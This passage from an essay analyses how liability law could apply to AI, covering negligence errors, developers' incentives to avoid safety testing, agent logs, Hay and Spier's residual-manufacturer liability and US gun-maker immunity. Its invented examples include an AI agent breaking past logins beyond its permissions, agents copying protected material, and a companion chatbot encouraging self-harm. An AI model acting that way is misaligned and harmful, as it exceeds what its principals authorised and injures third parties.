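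In general, let q(x) be the chance of liability at care level x and H(x) the expected harm. The firm minimizes x + q(x)H(x), while society wants to minimize x + H(x). At the efficient level of care, the firm has a reason to add more if

−q′(x)H(x) > −(1 − q(x))H′(x)

The left side is the firm's gain from being less likely to be held liable when it takes more care. The right side is the part of the reduction in harm that the firm ignores because it may escape liability. The two sides need not be equal, so errors that are equally likely in both directions need not cancel out. The same problem arises under comparative fault if q(x) stands for the firm's share of the damages and that share rises with its carelessness.

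When firms sometimes escape liability, a traditional remedy is to multiply damages by one over the chance of liability. Calfee and Craswell show that this makes damages too high when a negligent firm owes the whole loss. With the second set of chances, a firm taking standard care faces a 15% chance of liability, so the traditional multiplier is about 6.7, which would push the firm to extra care. Any multiplier between about 2.4 and 4.3 would produce standard care. With the first set, the court would have to reduce damages slightly, to below about 94% of the loss. Courts are unlikely to know the chances well enough to make such adjustments.

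Kamin and Rachlinski expect hindsight bias to make firms overspend on safety, which follows if extra care still gives a firm a good chance of winning in court. If juries found negligence after every accident, whatever the firm did, the firm's costs would equal the total costs to society and it would choose standard care, as it would under strict liability.

Nobody has measured these chances for AI firms. The second set seems more realistic for harms like the wholesaler's, because courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss and a victim may be unable to prove which firm was careless. The first set may be more realistic for a death that draws wide publicity.

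### Reasons not to look for risks

Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models, and the argument also applies to disclosing risks. This is especially worrying because society depends on the same developers to discover new, poorly understood risks. In recent complaints, plaintiffs use developers' decisions about testing as evidence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. Proof that a developer knew of a serious risk might justify punitive damages on top of compensation.

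Another invented example shows when the argument holds. A lab can run a $5,000 test to learn how its model gets past logins, then make a $10,000 fix that cuts expected harm from $100,000 to $50,000. Suppose victims win 40% of the time whatever the lab does. Without the test, the lab expects to pay $40,000 in damages. Testing and fixing costs it $35,000 including expected damages, so it tests. Now suppose the test report raises a victim's chance of winning to 60%, even after the fix. Testing and fixing then costs the lab $45,000, so it prefers not to test, although testing and fixing would save society a net $35,000.

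Courts can treat a failure to investigate as negligence in itself. In the example, the lab would test if victims had more than a 45% chance of winning against a lab that had not tested. But the court would have to decide which test a careful developer would have run and what it would have found. That is feasible for a familiar failure such as bypassing logins, but much harder for a danger that nobody outside the lab has thought of, where the lab's own research matters most. A duty to test also does not require the lab to publish its results.

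Courts can also draw conclusions from missing records. *Acting with AI* proposes that they treat incomplete or selectively designed logs as evidence of a defective design, and in some cases require the party that controlled the logging to prove it was not at fault. This works for logs of an agent's actions, because a court knows such logs could exist, but less well for research a lab never started, because nobody would notice that the results were missing.

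Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would let a victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much like a human criminal or intentional wrongdoer, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. The wholesaler, for instance, could rely on the break-in itself. In a weaker version, the jury may infer that the developer was careless. In a stronger one, the developer loses unless it proves it was careful. Under the stronger version, test records would help the defense, since a lab that had never tested its model would have little to show the jury. But the lab would still have a reason not to record a danger it did not intend to fix.

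Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine gives lawyers less reason to uncover how a firm made its decisions, because they can win without proving carelessness. This can weaken deterrence, since the harm such findings do to a firm's reputation can deter it more than having to pay damages. Ramakrishnan still expects lawyers to investigate, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved.

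These replies only partly answer the argument, and they answer it better for testing than for disclosure. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change in liability rules can fully solve the problem, and calls for regulators or neutral experts with the power to make developers investigate. Strict liability would solve part of the problem. A lab that had to pay for all harm would expect to lose $100,000 if it never tested the model and $65,000 if it tested and fixed it, whatever the lab's files contained. But the lab might still conceal findings that could help victims prove its model caused their losses.

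### Tracing fault through an AI system

The drawbridge case had one defendant and one decision. With an AI agent, several firms make decisions at different times, and the agent chooses many of the steps between those decisions and the harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user can argue that the request was lawful and general, and the developer that it made a general-purpose tool.

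Unpredictable behavior makes these answers more persuasive. *Acting with AI* explains that a developer cannot foresee which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot foresee the steps an agent will take. A court can reply that failures of this general kind were foreseeable, but that shows only that somebody should have taken care, not how to divide the fault. A court also cannot easily judge a model by comparing it with others. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to decide whether the comparison should include models with the same architecture, models doing the same task, or whole systems with the tools that other firms have added.

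The framework in *Acting with AI*, which relies on the agent's log, avoids looking inside the model. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
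4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects outsiders or that nobody can reverse, without asking for confirmation?

The hotel had told its agent to buy roses but had not authorized it to break in to get them. Under the framework, this is like hiring an independent contractor, where a client who sets the goal but does not control the methods is generally not liable for them. The hotel would probably not be liable unless it had knowingly given the agent permission to break in, and the court would then consider the firms that had let the agent do so without a confirmation step.

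However, if no recorded chain connects the harm to the user's goal, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, the framework treats the system as having departed from its task. Under the framework, the user is then not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. If a person acts on an AI system's advice, as lawyers did when they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, fault depends on whether the system made its uncertainty and sources clear. A lawyer who ignored clear warnings would bear most of the blame.

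This method is better at separating the user's fault from the firms' than at dividing fault between the developer and the deployer. A court may learn from a log that the agent never asked before breaking in, but not whether the lab should have trained it to ask or the software firm should have blocked the login. But that division determines which firm has a reason to invest in safety. Mukherjee and Chang try to cover the whole supply chain with a causal graph that links developers, firms that adapt the model, deployers and users. A court would examine how each AI system in the graph pursued goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as indirect evidence of the choices people made. Building the graph would require evidence from every firm, including firms whose own evidence might lose them the case.

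*Acting with AI* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested its framework against court decisions and that the party most likely to be liable often controls the log. It recommends tamper-evident storage and standard formats for logs. Someone would have to impose those requirements before the accident, so this method of judging fault afterward still depends partly on rules made in advance.

### What a court gains by waiting

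Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards explains why it can still be worth waiting until after an accident to decide what care the law required. A rule costs more to write than a standard, but lawmakers bear that extra cost only once, while the extra cost of interpreting a standard recurs each time someone applies it. Suppose a rule about agents and logins costs $2,000,000 more to write than a general duty of care, but saves each firm $10,000 in legal advice. The rule pays for itself once more than 200 firms use it. If only a dozen firms face the question, each in different circumstances, it is cheaper to wait and let courts study the accidents that happen.

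Firms deploy AI agents in huge numbers, which favors rules, but what the agents can do changes quickly, which favors standards. According to Mukherjee and Chang, by 2026 commercial tools routinely created teams of agents in response to a single instruction. A detailed rule written for chatbots a few years earlier could easily have failed to cover the risks of such teams, whereas a duty of reasonable care would have applied to them from the start.

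Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because of this flexibility. Releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws may be reckless if no other model has that ability. Once many models have it, the same release may help defenders more than attackers. A court can take that change into account, while a rule that names a forbidden capability stays the same until someone amends it.

A court may also know things at trial that nobody knew when the firm released its model, such as a cheap safeguard that would have prevented the harm. Blaming the firm for not using a safeguard it had no way to discover would repeat the hindsight error. But if ordinary testing would have revealed the safeguard, a firm that expects a well-informed court has a reason to test before release. Judging care after an accident is most useful for risks that the firm could have discovered but a legislature could not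 have listed.

Each verdict can also make it clearer to other firms how much care courts require. But most civil suits settle before trial, as Kamin and Rachlinski note, and other firms learn little about that standard from a settlement.

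## Should a manufacturer pay when its customer harms someone else?

Strict liability avoids many of these errors, but a legislature still has to decide who pays, often choosing between the company that made a product and the customer who was using it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats liability for the most advanced AI models as mainly a question about customers who misuse a model and harm third parties.

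Ordinary products raise the same question. A lawnmower can fling a stone into a neighbor's eye, and a criminal can shoot someone with a legally made gun. US courts have traditionally refused to hold the maker liable if the product worked as designed, and Congress barred most such lawsuits against gun makers in 2005. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) works out which rule would lead makers and customers to take the right precautions.

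### Customers who can pay

In their model, many makers compete to sell a product that sometimes injures third parties. The chance that one unit causes an injury is π(x, y), where x is the maker's spending on safety and y is the customer's spending on precautions. An injury costs the third party d. The customer has assets w at that point, and the makers can always pay. Customers can see how safe a product is before they buy it, but makers cannot see or control what customers do with it afterward. Leaving aside ordinary production costs, each unit costs society

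x + y + π(x, y)d

Suppose w is at least d and only the customer is liable. Competition keeps the price down to the maker's costs, so the customer pays x through the price, y for precautions and π(x, y)d in expected damages. These add up to the whole cost to society. The customer therefore takes efficient care and will pay an extra dollar for any safety feature that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. A maker that leaves out such a feature loses the sale to a competitor. The customer also buys the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the harm to strangers.

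The hotel in the earlier example bought the cheaper, untested agent. If it had to pay for break-ins and could tell which agent was safer, it would choose the tested one, even if nobody could sue the maker.

### Customers who cannot pay

In an invented example, let d be 100 and w be 40. A product with no safety features has a 20% chance of causing the harm if the customer is careless. The maker can add a feature that costs 4 and lowers the chance by 8 percentage points. The customer can take a first precaution that costs 1 and lowers the chance by 4 points, and a second that costs 2 and lowers it by 3 points. All three measures are worthwhile for society.

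| Who pays for the harm | Safety feature | Customer's precautions | Chance of harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, who can pay all 100 | Yes | Both | 5% | 12 |
| Customer, who can pay only 40 | No | First only | 16% | 17 |
| Customer pays 40, maker pays 60 | Yes | First only | 8% | 13 |
| Maker pays all 100 | Yes | Neither | 12% | 16 |

When only the customer is liable and can pay only 40, the feature saves the customer 3.2 in expected damages but adds 4 to the price, so customers won't buy the safer product and manufacturers won't make it. The second precaution isn't worth taking either, since it costs 2 and saves the customer 1.2. Customers also buy too much of the product, because its risks cost them only 7.4 on average (1 for the first precaution and 6.4 in damages) but cost society 17.

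Under what Hay and Spier call residual-manufacturer liability, the customer pays as much of the damages as possible and the maker pays the rest, which is 60 here. The maker now adds 8.8 to the price, 4 for the feature and 4.8 for its own expected damages. The customer's total cost, including the first precaution and 3.2 in expected damages, is 13, the same as society's. If a maker left out the feature, the customer's total would be 17, so customers would buy from another maker. Makers therefore provide the right amount of safety, and customers buy the right quantity.

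But customers still take too little care. When a customer decides whether to take the second precaution, it has already paid the price and stands to lose only 40. Requiring the maker to pay all 100 would worsen this, because the customer would have no reason to take even the first precaution.

The 60/40 split works better here than the fixed shares in the three-party example, where nobody took care. The maker pays only 60% of the damages, but the customer, who bears the other 40%, can see the safety feature and is willing to pay for it. The maker can't reward the customer's precautions in the same way because it can't see them.

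Hay and Spier prove that residual-manufacturer liability is the best strict liability rule when customers have the same assets and are equally likely to cause harm. The proof does not compare it with negligence. It also leaves out legal costs, so the rule makes sense in practice only if the harm customers cannot pay for is large enough to justify more lawsuits. Two other assumptions are doubtful for AI, because many users cannot tell how safe an agent is and even a large developer may be unable to pay for the worst harms.

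The rule could also help with customers who have money but are hard to catch, since someone who pays for only 40% of the harm they cause has much the same incentives as someone who can afford only 40%. A tax on the product or compulsory insurance for customers could reduce sales to the right level, but neither alone would persuade manufacturers to add the safety feature.

### When some customers are more dangerous than others

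Residual-manufacturer liability can do more harm than good when customers differ in how much harm they are likely to cause. Suppose half of a product's buyers are safe, each causing expected harm of 10, and half are dangerous, each causing expected harm of 100. None of them can pay damages, and the manufacturer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must add the average expected harm, 55, to everyone's price.

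How much the price should include for harm depends on which buyers a higher price would drive away. If four safe buyers leave for each dangerous one, five lost sales prevent harm of 4 × 10 + 100 = 140, or 28 per sale, so the price should include 28. Residual-manufacturer liability adds 55, which is 27 too much, and customer-only liability adds nothing, which is 28 too little. If buyers responded in the same way at every price, the two rules would be almost equally bad. If dangerous buyers were the first to leave, residual-manufacturer liability would add too little rather than too much, but it would still be better than adding nothing.

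Hay and Spier give a more extreme example. A product costs $10 to make. Most buyers (99%) cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. Everyone should have the product because each buyer values it at more than the cost of making it plus the harm they cause, though for the dangerous buyers the difference is only a cent. When makers owe nothing, they charge $10 and everyone buys. When makers must pay for the harm, it adds an average of $3 per sale, so the price rises to $13 and the safe buyers stop buying. Only the dangerous buyers remain, and the price rises to $310.

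A court could correct the price by reducing the damages the maker pays, to about half in the first example. But the court would have to know how each group responds to prices, and lower damages would also give the maker less reason to design a safer product.

A maker that can identify dangerous customers has the better option of refusing to serve them. Ramakrishnan explains that a developer can monitor requests and suspend users if it keeps its model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The exception is therefore more serious for models with published weights.

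Even when a company can block harmful customers, it may be best to make it pay only part of the damages they can't. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, modeled an online platform that charges businesses to reach its users and can pay to detect harmful ones. Suppose a harmful business gains 44 from each dealing with a user and has a 50% chance of causing harm of 100, so each dealing costs society 6 on average. The business can pay only 40 in damages, and the platform charges it 16 per dealing, the most that harmless businesses will pay. With no liability, the platform would earn 16 from each harmful dealing and do nothing to find the business. If the platform had to pay the remaining 60 in damages, it would lose 14 on average from each dealing and spend too much on blocking. If it owed 44 instead, it would spend the right amount, because its average loss would be 6, the same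 as society's.

### When customers' wealth is hidden

The second exception concerns the quality of the product. Suppose some customers can pay all 100 in damages, others can pay nothing, and makers cannot tell which is which. Customers with no assets take no precautions, so even with the safety feature they have a 12% chance of causing harm. Under residual-manufacturer liability, the maker must charge them 16, which is 4 for the feature and 12 for expected damages. It should charge only 4 to customers who can pay their own damages, but customers with no assets would then claim that they can pay too.

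Makers get around this by offering a second version that also adds 16 to the price but spends all of it on safety. Solvent customers choose this version because they must pay for any accident, while customers with no assets gain nothing from choosing it. But a solvent customer who takes both precautions has only a 5% chance of causing an accident with the ordinary version, so they are paying for 12 of extra safety features that can prevent at most 5 of expected harm.

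Hay and Spier find that residual-manufacturer liability is still better in this case if enough customers are insolvent. If most can pay, holding only the customers liable is better. An AI developer could avoid some of this waste by asking business customers for proof of insurance to learn which of them can pay.

### The gun shop and the AI company

The researcher Ege Erdil reaches a related conclusion about AI, starting with the example of a school shooting. If the law holds the gun shop liable, the shop can require each buyer to have insurance against committing a violent crime, and insurers will charge risky buyers more or refuse them. Liability for the shop therefore also affects buyers. Holding only the shooter liable has no comparable effect on the shop, and most school shooters have too little money to compensate anyone. If the law instead required gun owners to buy insurance, it would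 not stop someone who stole a gun, and a shop that wasn't liable would have no more reason to guard its guns than a computer store has to guard its laptops.

Erdil concludes that if a technology can do enormous harm, the law should hold liable whoever is most able to pay, usually the largest company involved. That company can pass the cost on through its contracts. If the likely harms are small enough for users to pay, the law should instead hold liable whoever can most directly prevent them, usually the user. This avoids the expense of those contracts. On this view, people disagree about AI liability mainly because they disagree about how much damage AI could do. Erdil accepts that holding the largest companies liable would favor them over smaller competitors, which would have to buy insurance.

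Residual-manufacturer liability gives a similar result without requiring a legislature to decide which harms are large. A user with assets of 40 would pay all of a harm of 30 but only 4% of a harm of 1,000, and the manufacturer would pay the rest. The user would have something to lose in both cases.

Critics of Erdil's argument objected that some of the benefits of guns go to people who don't pay for them, as Herbosch had said of AI agents. A robber may avoid a shop because the clerk might be armed, but the gun maker earns nothing from that. One critic added that nobody can count the murders that did not happen, and that many effects of AI, such as a chatbot's influence on an election, will be just as hard to price.

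Erdil replied that governments should estimate such benefits and pay for them, as the United States supports domestic shipbuilding partly for its value in wartime. The government could pay people who stop crimes directly, since paying a reward, unlike collecting damages, does not require the other party to have money. Erdil also argued that the unpriced benefits need not be as large as the unpriced harms, and expected many of AI's benefits to come from new products that people pay for. Erdil conceded that governments may estimate the benefits badly, which might be a reason not to hold gun manufacturers liable, but argued that this matters less when a technology could do very great harm.

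These replies are more convincing for benefits to customers than for benefits to everyone else. If liability raises the price of an AI model, customers who value it highly will still buy it. But outsiders who benefit, such as people whose software becomes safer because a researcher used the model to find flaws in that software, have no say in the purchase. This is another reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, which lets a court weigh such benefits.

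### Can only the designer prevent misuse?

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues for making manufacturers liable even when users could easily have been more careful. His example is an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept raising the landing gear by mistake as they landed, until someone put a small rubber wheel on that lever. Any one pilot could have paid more attention, but with enough pilots and landings, some were bound to make the mistake. Wentworth argues that with enough users, some are also bound to misuse a product deliberately, so only the designer can realistically prevent misuse across all users.

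According to Wentworth, companies held liable for harm their customers cause could still sell any product whose benefits exceeded its harms, by including the damages in the price. Car makers liable for every crash would in effect become car insurers, and might install sensors that detect alcohol near the driver's seat. AI companies liable for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) might license celebrities' faces, remove the worst users and make their safeguards harder to bypass.

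The claim that only designers can prevent misuse is overstated. Some customers will always be careless, but the threat of liability can reduce their number, as the first precaution in the table shows. If the designer pays for all the harm, customers lose that incentive to be careful.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the essay, is that carelessness and malice call for different treatment. One design change can prevent mistakes cheaply because it spares millions of users from having to be constantly careful. A malicious user, however, can prevent the harm at no cost by choosing not to cause it, while a designer has to anticipate opponents who adapt to every safeguard. Wentworth himself proposes that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and in cases of malice that is the user.

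Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, agree that malicious users could in theory avoid the harm most easily, but point out that many are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. They therefore support holding platforms liable when the threat of liability does not deter these users. They consider the case strongest when the victims are bystanders, such as a celebrity whose face appears in a deepfake, because bystanders cannot avoid the harm by leaving the platform.

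Wentworth replied to the reader that the manufacturer should pay the victim first and then sue the person who caused the harm on purpose. With d at 100 and w at 40, the manufacturer would pay 100, recover 40 and bear 60, as under residual-manufacturer liability. The main difference is that the manufacturer, not the victim, would have to find the culprit and take the risk of failing. Another reader noted that a chainsaw maker would then want to charge Bill Gates less than an ordinary customer, because it could recover more from him. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers also charge rich customers less when they can see who is rich.

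Readers also asked whether Boeing should have paid for the September 11 attacks. One argued that higher fares would have reduced flying but not terrorism, because terrorism depends on how many people want to commit it. In Hay and Spier's terms, the harm from selling one more aircraft is close to zero, so adding the average harm to the price only discourages useful flights. The same may be true of an AI model that a few determined criminals would use at any price. Liability could still lead the developer to build better safeguards, but the higher price would also drive away harmless customers.

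It is also unclear how far back along the supply chain liability should go. In 1995, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb that he made from fertilizer and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. Hay and Spier leave open whether the suppliers of the fertilizer, fuel and truck should have paid. One of Wentworth's readers compared an AI model to steel, a material that other firms turn into products. If the law divided the maker's 60 between an AI lab and the software firm that builds on its model, each could again ignore part of the harm it could prevent. Making the software firm pay all 60 would give it a reason to choose a safer model, but only if it could tell which models were safer.

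## What happened after US gun makers were given immunity?

In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers, which settled how far back along the supply chain liability should go. By then, victims and cities had spent more than 20 years trying to make those companies pay.

### The lawsuits before 2005

In 1981, a robber shot Olen Kelley, a Maryland grocery store worker, with a cheap revolver from R.G. Industries. Kelley sued, and in 1985 Maryland's highest court ruled in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* that the revolver was not defective, because it had fired as designed, and that selling handguns in general was not abnormally dangerous. But the court created a new strict liability for "Saturday night specials", cheap and easily hidden handguns that it considered useful mainly for crime. Anyone who made or sold one would have to compensate an innocent person whom a criminal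 shot with it. In 1988 the state legislature replaced this liability with a board that decided in advance which handguns dealers could sell.

Later plaintiffs mostly blamed the way companies distributed guns. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a federal jury found several makers negligent in 1999 for letting their guns reach the illegal market, but New York's highest court decided in 2001 that makers did not owe the victims a duty of care in how they distributed guns. Cities also sued, starting with New Orleans on October 30, 1998, which argued mainly that guns lacked safety features. Chicago sued two weeks later, claiming that the industry had created a public nuisance by supplying guns that ended up in the city illegally. Within a year of the New Orleans suit, 28 more cities and counties had sued.

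Smith & Wesson, which faced several of these suits, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration in March 2000. The company promised to put locks on its handguns and to develop guns that only their owners could fire. It also agreed to stop supplying dealers unless they followed a code of conduct for every gun they sold, including those made by other companies. Andrew Cuomo, then the federal housing secretary, warned that makers who refused to sign would suffer "death by a thousand cuts". The other large makers refused anyway, and gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson. Its British owner had bought the company for $112.5 million in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million, not counting debts the buyer took over. The next administration did not enforce the agreement.

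Under the threat of liability, only one company had promised safer guns and more careful dealers, and its customers could buy from competitors that had promised nothing. The boycott was also a political protest, so the fall in the company's price does not measure what the safety features would have cost.

### What the 2005 Act bars

President George W. Bush signed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act on October 26, 2005, after the Senate passed it 65 to 31 and the House 283 to 144. The Act bars civil suits in state and federal courts against gun makers, sellers and their trade associations over harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun or ammunition. It covers suits seeking fines or court orders as well as damages. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lists six exceptions.

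| Exception | Suits that can still go ahead |
|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | A victim's suit against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a violent or drug crime |
| Negligent entrustment or negligence per se | A suit against a seller who supplied a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence in itself |
| Knowing violation | A suit against a maker or seller who knowingly violated a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm |
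| Contract or warranty | A suit over a broken promise in the purchase of the gun |
| Defect | A suit over injury from a defective design or manufacture during intended or foreseeable use, unless a deliberate criminal act fired the gun |
| Federal enforcement | A suit by the US Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws |

A proximate cause is one that is legally close enough to a harm to make someone responsible for it. A harm can have several proximate causes, but under the defect exception a criminal shooting counts as the only one.

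That restriction weakens the incentive to prevent accidents as well as crimes. In Pennsylvania, a teenager pointed a Springfield Armory handgun at a friend and pulled the trigger, believing that the gun could not fire without its magazine. It fired and killed the friend. The victim's parents sued the maker for leaving out a part that stops a gun from firing when the magazine is removed. Other handguns commonly have this part, which has existed for at least a century. But the shooter had committed involuntary manslaughter, and because that is a crime, the missing part did not count as a cause under the Act. In 2020 a state appeals panel became the first court to hold the whole Act unconstitutional, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. If the teenager had accidentally shot himself, the defect exception might have allowed a suit over the same missing part.

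### The arguments over immunity

The Act's supporters argued that a company should not pay for harm that a criminal causes with a product that worked as intended. They also feared that damages and legal bills would make it harder for law-abiding people to buy guns. A third argument was that legislatures, rather than courts, should make the rules. The Act's findings warn that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" could expand liability in ways no legislature had contemplated. Some plaintiffs had described their aims in similar terms. Joseph Ganim, mayor of Bridgeport, Connecticut, described his city's suit as "creating law with litigation", because the industry's lobbying had kept legislatures from acting. Cuomo's warning also supported the argument, since a company facing dozens of suits might give in without any court finding it at fault.

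Opponents replied that makers profit from gun sales and should bear some responsibility for the results, as Chicago's mayor, Richard M. Daley, argued when his city sued. The Pennsylvania panel objected that Congress had taken over a field of law that belonged to state courts and legislatures. Critics could also cite the many city suits that courts had already dismissed by 2005 as proof that the industry did not need immunity, though gun makers had to pay their lawyers even in the cases they won.

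The economic disagreement depends largely on whether gun makers and dealers can reduce crime at a reasonable cost. If they can, immunity removes a reason to do so, whereas liability mainly raises the price of guns for everyone if they can't.

### Suits that fit the exceptions

Dealers could still be held liable if they sold to obviously dangerous buyers or helped someone get around a background check. In 2016, a Missouri store paid $2.2 million to settle a suit after it sold a gun to a woman with schizophrenia, whose mother had phoned beforehand to ask the store not to. The woman killed her father with the gun. In the first two damages cases to reach a jury after the Act, one jury found for an Alaska store and the other ordered Badger Guns, a Wisconsin store, to pay about $6 million over the shooting of police officers.

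Suits against gun makers usually need the exception for knowing violations of a statute, and courts have disagreed for years about which statutes it covers. Defendants want to limit it to laws written specifically about guns, while plaintiffs want to include any law that could apply to a gun sale. Everytown Law's *IV. Predicate Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue the industry, describes how courts settled between these positions. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that New York City could not use a general public nuisance law to meet the exception, but that a statute could qualify if it expressly regulates guns, if courts have already applied it to gun sales, or if it clearly concerns such sales. In 2009 another appeals court held that California's ordinary negligence law did not qualify merely because the state had written it into its legal code.

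The families of nine victims of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut sued Remington, whose Bushmaster brand made the rifle used to kill 20 children and six adults. They argued that the company's advertising had promoted criminal use of the rifle and so violated Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2016. The state's highest court revived it in 2019 under the immunity law's exception for statutory violations, reasoning that Congress could easily have limited that exception to violations of gun laws if it had wanted to. In 2022, the families announced a settlement of $73 million.

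Remington had gone bankrupt by then, and its four insurers paid the settlement. This gave other gun makers' insurers a reason to look at how their clients advertise, though it could not make Remington more careful. Insurers had much less reason to look at how the guns work, because the successful argument was about marketing and Remington never had to defend the rifle's design at trial.

The word "knowingly" creates another problem, because a company that expects to be liable only for what it knows may prefer not to find out, like the AI lab that avoids a test because the report could help a plaintiff. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A federal court in Maine did so in 2025, when it let a suit go ahead against an online seller that had allegedly sold to a 16-year-old through a website that never asked a buyer's age. The plaintiff still has to show more than an ordinary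 lack of curiosity, by proving that the seller believed illegal sales were highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*

The Supreme Court first ruled on the Act on June 5, 2025. Mexico had sued seven US gun makers and a distributor over guns that traffickers bought from American dealers and took to drug cartels. Mexico tried to use the exception for knowing violations by arguing that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. Mexico said the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, did not impose controls that would have stopped such sales, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

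All nine justices agreed that this was not enough. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had described a broad pattern of misconduct instead of particular illegal sales, so it had to meet a high standard to show that the makers took part. Failing to impose controls was "passive nonfeasance", which rarely amounts to aiding a crime. Making guns that cartel members happened to like also did not show that the makers took part in the crimes. She added that Mexico's reading would let the exception "swallow most of the rule".

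The ruling on controls matters most for safety investment. A maker can cut off a dealer whose guns police keep recovering after crimes, or refuse to supply dealers without security checks, as Smith & Wesson promised in 2000. A maker that does neither usually owes no damages under federal aiding-and-abetting law.

The decision left room for suits over specific sales and for suits under state law. In September 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed a claim against a retailer that had allegedly known about a particular straw purchaser, someone who buys a gun for another person. The same month, a federal judge in Vermont relied on the Supreme Court's reasoning to dismiss claims against a maker and a distributor over a mass shooting in California.

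### State laws written to fit the Act

State legislatures could help plaintiffs by passing statutes about gun sales, because the exception applies when a company knowingly violates one. New York did this first, in 2021. Its law requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" against theft, straw purchases and other unlawful sales, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Everytown Law counts ten states with such laws.

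The City of Rochester's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) lists what this New York city thinks gun makers must do under such a law: use available data to find the few dealers who sell a disproportionate number of crime guns, require dealers by contract to report that information, and take corrective action against the worst. Mexico had also complained that makers did not supervise their dealers. New York's law makes that failure a possible violation of a gun statute, but a plaintiff must still prove that the maker knowingly violated the statute and that the violation caused the harm.

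In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld New York's law, rejecting the industry's argument that the 2005 Act overrides it. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed only because an earlier decision bound him, and called the law an attempt at an "end-run" around the Act. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal (Perrotta, 2026, *SCOTUS Upholds NY Law Allowing Lawsuits Against Gunmakers*). Declining an appeal does not endorse the lower court's decision, so other courts can still disagree.

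The industry is still challenging these laws elsewhere. In September 2026 another appeals court let a challenge to New Jersey's law proceed. Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, argues that the federal Act overrides that law. In October a judge ruled that the Act does not protect magazine makers (Knighton, 2026, *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA*). In December the Supreme Court declined to halt suits against gun makers over a shooting in Washington, D.C. (Edwards, 2026, *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight*).

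Congress could close most of these routes. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft, would limit the exception for knowing violations to federal gun statutes and to state equivalents that impose "specific and concrete obligations". A duty to use "reasonable" controls would probably not be specific enough to qualify. The draft would also override state laws that create liability for criminal misuse, extend the immunity to magazines and other accessories, and make losing plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal fees.

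New York's law has partly brought back the practice of judging fault after a shooting. The 2005 Act was meant to establish in advance that gun makers would not pay, but under the state law a court can decide afterward which controls would have been reasonable. The appeals court saw nothing unusual in this because reasonableness is a familiar legal standard. But makers again face the uncertainty about the required level of care that Craswell and Calfee studied.

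### What researchers have measured

The most useful study of litigation is about gun dealers. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) examined Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, where police sent undercover buyers into gun stores and the cities then sued dealers suspected of illegal sales. The researchers counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of retail sale. They checked whether the trend changed when the stings took place and compared the three cities with cities that had no stings.

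In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). In Detroit, the number of new crime guns fell gradually. Gary had no significant change. The comparison cities showed no change at the same time as Chicago or Detroit, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation.

Some dealers evidently could do something about crime, and they did it when the authorities had caught them or might catch them next. But the stings and the lawsuits came together, so the study cannot separate the fear of damages from the fear of prosecution or bad publicity. It also measures the supply of new guns rather than shootings, and criminals can turn to older guns. The result shows little about immunity, too. Knowingly selling to a straw purchaser is illegal, so the 2005 Act still allows many suits over such sales.

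Some evidence also supports regulating dealers. Everytown Research cites a 2009 study by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli in which gun trafficking within states was 64% lower where regulation and oversight of dealers were strong. The study compared places that may differ in other ways, and it concerned inspections and licensing, not lawsuits.

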